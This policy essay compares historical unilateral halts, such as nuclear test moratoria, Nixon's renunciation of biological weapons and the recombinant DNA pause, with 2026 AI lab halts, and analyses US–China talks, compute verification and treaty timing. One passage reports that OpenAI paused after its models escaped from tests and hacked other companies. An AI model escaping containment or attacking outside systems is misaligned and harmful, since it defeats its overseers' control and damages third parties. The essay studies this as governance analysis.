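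The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy said in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that it carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after many months of secret preparation. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby.

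According to Kennedy, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests of roughly one megaton or more before the moratorium, and the United States 20. Two months after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, its total had reached 30, while the American total was still 20. Kennedy was arguing for new American tests, but he acknowledged that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority.

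The end of the moratorium also released a large backlog of tests. After it ended, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, a rate of about 150 a year. The earlier rate for all three powers, counting only atmospheric tests, was just under 40 a year. Britain also resumed testing, although Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance in its government and no strong lobbying for tests from its military or atomic scientists. Still, an informal arrangement without inspectors had stopped all three powers from testing for nearly three years.

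### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. He also announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev later called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Eight weeks after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

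Kennedy gave up little with his pledge because the United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons, because underground tests became routine.

Leaving out underground tests also removed the main obstacle to an agreement, which was the dispute over inspections. Kennedy had been willing to accept as few as five or six a year, but Khrushchev would allow no more than three. A limited ban needed no inspectors because both sides could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance. American officials later noticed Soviet "technical violations", and the United States had its own problems, including a 1970 test that leaked a large radioactive cloud. The two governments mostly spared each other public criticism, according to the National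 Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years.

It is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had been corresponding in secret. The chief American negotiator believed Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China. The pledge probably made it easier to reach an agreement that both sides had come to want.

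### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a strategy of this kind in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side takes a small conciliatory step and invites the other to match it. If the other side does, the first takes a larger step, and so on. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his six conditions. In short, the side that begins should:

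- make its next step riskier only as far as the opponent has reciprocated
- vary its steps, using science, trade and law as well as weapons
- keep the opponent from predicting where and when the next step will come
- sincerely want to reduce tension
- announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite a response
- continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once.

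Matthew Bunn explains in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the opponent that something has changed. These aims conflict because an opponent can easily dismiss a step that takes little effort to undo.

Supporters of GRIT cite the events of 1963, when Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after Kennedy's speech and the two governments soon agreed to install a hotline. Bunn also cites matching cuts in defence budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of material for bombs. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode as "the Kennedy experiment", thought it stalled that autumn partly because it had worked so well that the Soviet Union began to propose steps of its own, and the US government feared losing control.

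It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the events of 1963 are evidence that one friendly step can lead to others, but hardly a test of Osgood's full method. Broader support comes from Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street*, which studies four decades of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China and defends strategies that combine cooperative first steps with reciprocal responses.

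GRIT cannot work on a government that does not want an agreement. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. However, *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) found from declassified documents that the United States did not favour a treaty at the time. Better-designed Soviet concessions would probably have made no difference.

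Osgood's conditions are still useful for judging how a halt is carried out. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) attributes the failure of earlier American and Soviet gestures to the lack of a consistent policy, advance notice or any explanation of what the other side could do in return. Most of the AI halts of 2026 also came with little notice and no explanation of what a matching step would be.

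### Gorbachev's 19 months

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to meeting Osgood's conditions. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, but the United States did not join. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, count more than 20 American tests in the 19 months before the moratorium ended in February 1987.

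The United States had military reasons to refuse. It was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a joint halt would keep the Americans from catching up. Some of his officials also suspected Gorbachev of trying to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme.

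Many in the administration also remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without inspections, according to Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow. Gorbachev announced the halt publicly only a day after writing to Reagan about it, which Matlock described as typical Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. The Americans were just as quick to make a public counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada.

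Gorbachev did more than earlier Soviet leaders to let outsiders check that testing had stopped. In 1986 he allowed American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This undermined the old argument that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitors, but it did not change Reagan's mind.

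The halt had some effect later. American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991. This one prompted a bill in Congress, and American tests stopped in 1992, seven years after his first moratorium.

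That second moratorium was part of a much faster exchange. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev replied with similar commitments on 5 October. Bidgood and Revill point out that both countries had finished modernising their forces and were on good terms, and that the Soviet Union badly needed to save money. Its officials expected the cuts to save about 11 billion roubles.

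Bush had sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before speaking in public. This does not fit well with Osgood's advice to be unpredictable, but a rival with time to prepare can respond sooner. But neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and in 2018 the US government, quoted in National Institute for Public Policy (2021), accused Russia of rejecting or avoiding its commitments.

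### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the American programme to defensive research, such as work on immunisation. He gave no end date, and in 1971 the United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities, so the halt was harder to reverse than a pause in testing.

Giving up biological weapons was still a modest military sacrifice. Nixon's scientific advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and hard to store, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also kept its chemical weapons. Officials worried that less developed countries could acquire biological weapons quite easily, so a general ban would protect an advantage the United States already had. Public anger at the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added to the pressure for a halt.

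Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty already under discussion. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but by March 1971 it had submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. The superpowers presented identical texts that August, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Judged by the treaty, Nixon's halt succeeded in less than two and a half years.

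But the Soviet Union did not stop. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian biotechnology but secretly developed biological weapons. The wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

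The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered this. The United States had publicised the destruction of its own stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, but Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews suggesting that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the proof. Some Soviet scientists also expected new methods in molecular biology to produce better weapons, which made the programme more valuable just as their government promised to give it up.

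### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would introduce DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group included leaders of the field such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical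 research, to write guidelines, and called for an international conference.

Nobody inspected laboratories, but no breach of the moratorium became known. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, but that a few experiments should still not be done. The most hazardous permitted experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The NIH published its guidelines in June 1976 and made its grants conditional on following them, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

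The moratorium was narrow, lasted about seven months and came before anyone was selling a product. Money soon made restraint harder. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material they had made with it. A Harvard group went to a British military laboratory for the strict containment it needed. Genentech's team used synthetic DNA, which was less restricted, and made human insulin first, in 1978.

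### Five points of comparison

| Halt | Cost to those who stopped | Could rivals see it? | Who had to follow | Value of what they gave up | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | Low, just after a test series | Mostly, but not preparations for new tests | United States and Britain | High over several years | Began within months |
| American atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low | Yes | Mainly the Soviet Union | Limited, since underground tests continued | Already announced |
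| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Low at first, then rising | Mostly | United States | High for the United States | Under way, on other nuclear issues |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Destruction of stocks, but not secret research | Mainly the Soviet Union | Low for the United States | A draft treaty existed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some lost research time | Partly, through colleagues and publications | Laboratories in many countries | High for science, with commercial value still to come | Called for in the same letter |

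These are a handful of well-known cases, and people may have forgotten many halts that nobody followed. The known cases are most useful for finding out which conditions AI labs share with the people who stopped.

Most of these halts required little sacrifice at first, which is why rivals distrusted some of them. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want rivals to match their step to choose one that requires a large sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, which may set it back by only days, is closer to the Soviet halt of 1958 than to the kind of step they recommend.

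An AI lab would find a long halt much harder to sustain than Gorbachev did. The Soviet Union could stop testing for 19 months because its existing weapons still deterred an attack while the Americans improved theirs. A lab that halts loses customers when a rival releases better models, and it still has to pay for its chips. It can therefore sustain a short halt, which convinces few rivals, more easily than a long one, which might convince them.

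Instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from another continent, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a new model. AI is closer to biology, where the same building can hold permitted and forbidden work. The Soviet state hid a large biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. An AI company would probably find that harder, since its employees can resign, talk to reporters or join a rival. But a lab would need to hide a training run for only a few months to gain an advantage.

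Evaluators checking a halt in pretraining would miss preparations like the Soviet Union's in 1961 if they looked only for training runs. A lab could keep its promise not to train while it built up an overhang, then start a very large run on the day it withdrew. Rivals may also resist inspection for reasons other than cheating. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and a lab that is further behind than the public believes has a similar reason to keep evaluators out.

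A large number of rivals does not rule out a joint halt. The nuclear halts involved two or three main powers, and France and China still stayed out of the 1963 treaty. Biologists had more success with their moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which involved many more laboratories. Most biologists depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. There are only a few leading AI labs, but they can do without grants and journals. In the United States, the government comes closest to the NIH's role in genetics because it could make a halt compulsory, though only for developers under its authority.

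Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless, and Kennedy gave up only some of his nuclear tests. The United States valued nuclear testing highly in 1985 and refused to join the Soviet halt. Judged by the value of the work, AI is a very hard case, because labs would have to stop the work their business is based on.

Because the labs are companies, a halt also lets their rivals take their customers, whereas neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could take the other's revenue by continuing nuclear tests. The postponed model also keeps much of its commercial value, so investors have a reason to press for its completion throughout the halt. Nixon could remove the temptation to return to biological weapons by destroying the stocks, but a lab that deleted its training data and plans would still have staff who knew how to build the model.

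The insulin race is the best historical warning of how commercial pressure can weaken a halt. Scientists kept to the genetics moratorium while the main rewards were discoveries and reputation, but the guidelines came under strain within three years, once companies and universities saw the prospect of a valuable drug. AI labs already had large businesses when they made their first public halts. However, companies can respond to incentives that do not work on states. Customers can demand safer products, insurers can raise prices, and a court can order a company to stop.

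Three of the halts came with a plan for what would follow. Kennedy had announced negotiations, Nixon supported a draft treaty, and the biologists asked for a conference within months. The Soviet halt of 1958 had no such plan, but Eisenhower's proposal for a meeting of experts gave both governments something to do before either had to trust the other. AI labs could do something similar fairly easily by inviting rivals' safety researchers to help decide what evidence would justify resuming, within the limits of antitrust law. But a lab cannot negotiate a treaty, and a halt meant to bind foreign developers needs governments willing to take it up.

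## A halt as an opening for agreement with China

China matters more than any other country to a halt by American labs, because its developers are the most likely to catch up. Some people therefore think American labs should keep going until China agrees to stop too. Others think the United States is more likely to get that agreement if it stops first.

### The case for stopping first

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop first. In the plan that Lifland describes, the country would:

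1. pause AI research and development as soon as possible
2. use the pause to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown
3. if the talks succeed, hold back dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely
4. if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens, resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

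As one example of a suitable deal, Lifland links to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). The institute wants to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

Lifland's first reason for pausing before the talks is to buy time, since diplomats would have more dangerous models to control if the labs kept working during negotiations. The second is to show China that the United States is serious. Beijing has little reason to believe American leaders who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Supporters of a halt can also argue that it would weaken the charge that the United States wants AI in order to dominate other countries, because a country with that aim would be unlikely to stop while it was ahead.

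Most campaigners for a pause do not ask for a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wants. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else, so nobody would have to stop alone. The AI Futures Project is an exception, although it too sees the American pause as a first step towards a joint one.

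### Seeking agreement without stopping

Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, would negotiate while American labs continued at a slower pace. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which limit the AI chips China can buy. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls help preserve the American lead, which gives American labs room to slow down.

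Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that the US lead also helps in negotiations. In May he said it was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing limits on AI at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Astral Codex Ten's imaginary supporter similarly argues that China has more reason to want a pause because it is losing.

If they are right, a halt would gradually weaken the American position. A joint freeze at the start would leave China 6 to 12 months behind, but if China prolonged the talks for that long, it could catch up before the freeze began. Lifland's plan includes a threat to resume, which works only if Beijing believes it. A more credible version might be a three-month halt that the United States renews only if China has stopped too, much as Eisenhower renewed his offer on nuclear tests year by year.

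In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a verifiable pause by labs in several countries at once, so that nobody would have to go first. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), technology analyst Rob Enderle called this practically impossible, saying no superpower would willingly slow down with so much at stake.

Anthropic promised to work with others on the systems that a credible pause would need, but until those systems exist, its proposal gives no lab a reason to stop. The AI Futures Project's plan can start immediately, but for a period only one side would have stopped.

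### How a halt might look from Beijing

The best Chinese evidence on whether a halt could lead to agreement is discouraging. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), written by five researchers at the university's AI governance centre, treats Anthropic's June proposal largely as a commercial move. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing three days before the proposal, and it released two new models five days after it. The researchers point out that Anthropic used figures to show danger that also advertised its abilities to investors, and that it was vague about its own willingness to slow down.

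They also doubt that Anthropic's idea of safety includes people outside the United States. Anthropic refuses to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but these limits leave room for foreign intelligence work. According to a Financial Times report they cite, Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who read this would have trouble seeing Anthropic as neutral.

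The Fudan researchers conclude that a pause based only on agreement among companies "risks becoming a rhetorical tool in state competition". Their paper is an academic analysis, not Chinese policy. They take many of their criticisms from Americans, including Trump adviser David Sacks, so the paper partly shows how American suspicion of the labs reaches Chinese readers.

They wrote before Anthropic or OpenAI had disclosed any halt. Anthropic's delay in November partly answers the complaint that it wanted others to stop while it carried on, but does little to remove the suspicion that its motives are commercial, because the delay came 11 days after the company's listing and its shares rose that day.

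Chinese officials could also take a halt as a sign of weakness. OpenAI stopped after its models escaped from tests and hacked other companies, so they might conclude that the Americans had lost control of their models and that this was a good moment to catch up. But the same accidents could make them worry about Chinese models built in similar ways.

A halt could look like a trick to hold followers back, since a leader that stops and then proposes a freeze is asking everyone else to stay behind. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, suspected Anthropic of a similar tactic against its competitors. American policy makes this suspicion easy to hold. On 16 November, three days before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's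 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

How far a halt should change Beijing's mind depends on how likely the Americans would be to halt if their fears were not sincere. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the fears are sincere. A six-week delay takes little sacrifice and brings good publicity, so they might expect it with a probability of 60% from sincere Americans and 40% from insincere ones. After seeing the delay, they should raise their estimate to

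(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39%

Any lab would be less likely to halt for a year, especially if it were insincere. If the probabilities are 30% for a sincere lab and 3% for an insincere one, the same calculation gives an 81% chance that the halt is sincere. These numbers are invented, but a halt long enough to convince Beijing could still use up the whole American lead.

Official Chinese statements are more encouraging than the Fudan analysis. During a visit to Washington in September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Days later, China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the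 two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

In public, the US government was more reluctant than China's to coordinate. But a government whose labs are behind gives up little by calling for coordination, and China does not appear to have offered to stop its own labs.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

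At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments began by discussing how to keep terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups from using the most powerful models, a narrower danger than the loss of human control. Semafor found that even people who saw value in the talks were wary of trusting China, while others thought the talks could backfire.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September alongside their trade talks (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name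 Trump prefers. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

The incident channel, which resembles the nuclear hotline of 1963, is meant to let either government promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident. In November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). They had also planned a round of the dialogue for that month, but it is unclear whether it took place.

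After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

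None of this limits how capable either country's models may become. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to their treaty, which would start with joint declarations about how governments use AI. The second stage would add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most important systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. By December 2026 the two countries had completed parts of the first two stages.

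Advance notice of training runs would be the most useful next step for a halt, because each government would then know which runs the other had planned and which it had stopped. If an accident led American labs to stop, Washington could also use the incident channel to tell Beijing the reason before rumours spread.

### Fitting the talks into the lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at about a year.

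Diplomacy has been slow by this standard. The governments agreed on the incident channel more than four months after their first discussions in May, and at six months they were still building it. A limit on AI development would be much harder to negotiate than such a channel. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks.

Checking compliance would take more time. Scher and colleagues measure computing sites in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and would start with the largest:

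| Task | Time after the agreement takes effect |
|---|---|
| Register sites with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent | 1 day |
| Register sites with more than 1,000 | 10 days |
| Register sites with more than 100 | 100 days |
| Register all sites with more than 16 | 2 years |
| Develop secure monitoring devices inside the chips | 2 to 5 years |

The two countries could meet the first dates only if they had already spent months finding their chips. Inspectors would have to work at the sites until the devices were ready, though less secure versions might take only months to develop.

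Suppose the United States halts today and the talks last nine months. If its lead is six months, China catches up three months before an agreement is signed. If the lead is 12 months, China is still three months behind at the signing, but it would catch up shortly before inspectors finished registering the sites with 100 to 1,000 chips.

The American lead does not have to last until all the checks are in place, because China would stop when the agreement took effect. But until the checks were in place, Washington would have to rely mostly on China's word and American spies. An American president who saw the lead disappear during the talks would be under great pressure to end the halt.

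### Ways to gain time

An interim freeze would help most. Both governments would forbid new training runs above a certain size while they negotiated the rest of the agreement. The American lead would then have to last only until the freeze began. If it began after three months, a six-month lead would shrink to about three months and then stay roughly the same. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China, so the two governments would have much longer to negotiate.

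A freeze on only the largest runs is also easier to check than the full treaty, because

training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in efficient training. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, a site with 100,000 such chips would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and a site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years. To enforce a freeze at that size, each government would mainly have to watch the other's largest sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites of 10,000 chips or more from their size and electricity use. A cheating government could still spread a run over several smaller sites.

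An interim freeze would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after two years with a ninth of the operations and stay well below the limit. The freeze would also not restrict post-training or research on new methods. It could therefore support negotiations for about a year, but it could not replace a fuller agreement.

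Limits on China's access to chips are another way to gain time. If they slowed Chinese labs to half their usual speed, a six-month lead would last through a year-long halt. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

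But new restrictions do not take away chips that Chinese labs already have. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Restrictions may therefore work too slowly to help much within six months, and they make a halt look more like an attempt to keep China behind. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already thought the latest restrictions would strain the improved relations between the US and China.

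The draft treaty uses chips as a reward instead. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another if inspectors tracked them, while countries outside the treaty could normally buy none. Chipmaking machines would need separate approval. This fits Amodei's position if Washington keeps its export controls during the talks and eases them once China accepts inspections. If Washington means to keep them permanently, China has much less to gain from joining.

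The two governments could also negotiate before anyone halts. Astral Codex Ten's supporter proposes that they agree in advance on a red line that would trigger a joint pause and on the conditions for ending it. The lead would not shrink during the talks, and neither side would have to stop first.

This is the most comfortable solution to the timing problem, but it gives up the signal a halt would send and lets the labs keep developing AI in the meantime. Nine months of talks starting in December 2026 would end in September 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher that year, possibly before the talks end. People who expect one much later have far less reason to halt first.

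### What each country would have to check

Computing sites are the most visible part. Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, satellite images and electricity use, and interview the technicians who build data centres. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre.

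The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This is stricter than a freeze at the frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times as many. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models.

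| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and could exceed the training limit in less than two weeks. That would violate the treaty, but the resulting model would not necessarily rival the best ones, which take far more computing power to train. The danger would grow if better methods let small training runs produce more capable models, so the draft treaty also restricts research.

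Research is the hardest part to check. Chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could install connections that are too slow for training but fast enough for running finished models. But a finished model can also help develop methods for training the next one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

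A country could obey every limit on training while its existing models kept doing research for the next generation of models. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which would expose trade secrets and customers' private data. Even an interim freeze would be less valuable than it would have been in 2025, because more research can now continue while training is stopped.

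The draft also relies on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how governments could carry out such checks, especially in countries that have signed an agreement, but leaves open which research to ban. But interviews will reveal less as AI does more of the research.

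Military and intelligence sites would remain largely closed to foreigners. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for inspectors there, which makes these sites an obvious place for a government to hide violations. The Fudan researchers already see a problem on the American side. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. China would struggle to trust an American halt if it could not rule out that work was continuing on those networks.

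Anthropic's embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence, since they can publish what they find. But Chinese officials have little reason to trust evaluators who work inside an American company on terms the company set.

### What a company's halt means for Washington

A halt by companies does not commit the US government to anything. Trump could praise it, ignore it or ask other companies to move faster. In November he was arguing against global rules, and Bessent wanted American labs to stay ahead. Chinese officials would know this. The Fudan researchers write that the pace of AI research increasingly follows "state priorities rather than corporate choices".

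The US government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 suggests what it might do if a lab refused to continue. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company declined. On 27 February the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, saying this could reduce its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. Nine weeks later, the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight other companies.

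The dispute was about how the military could use existing models, not about training new ones. Still, it showed that the government would punish a lab for refusing and could turn to that lab's rivals within months. It also showed that Anthropic was hard to replace completely, because the National Security Agency reportedly kept using the company's Mythos model.

The government has also shown how quickly it can restrict a lab. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, and the company withdrew both models from every customer. But an order to stop providing something is much easier to enforce than an order to invent something. The government's legal power to make a lab resume training is untested, and a successful run would need willing researchers.

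If one lab halted, Washington would not need to force it to resume. It could give contracts to the lab's rivals, help them get chips and electricity, and let them hire the halted lab's staff. If all the leading labs halted together, the government would have no equally capable American company to turn to. It would have to accept the halt, negotiate with the labs, or try to take over some of their work. A joint halt would therefore put more pressure on Washington to open talks with China, but also give it more reason to interfere.

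Labs can make talks easier even without the government's support. A halted lab could use its idle training clusters to test whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use without seeing trade secrets, then publish the results for experts in both countries. Scher and colleagues list such pilot projects among the steps people can take before there is a treaty. If the tests worked, they could shorten the negotiations and give Chinese officials better evidence of sincerity than a six-week delay.

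The G20 summit in Miami falls within Anthropic's delay, so Trump and Xi will probably meet while at least one leading American lab is holding back its next model. By early December, neither government appeared to have made the delay part of its talks with the other.
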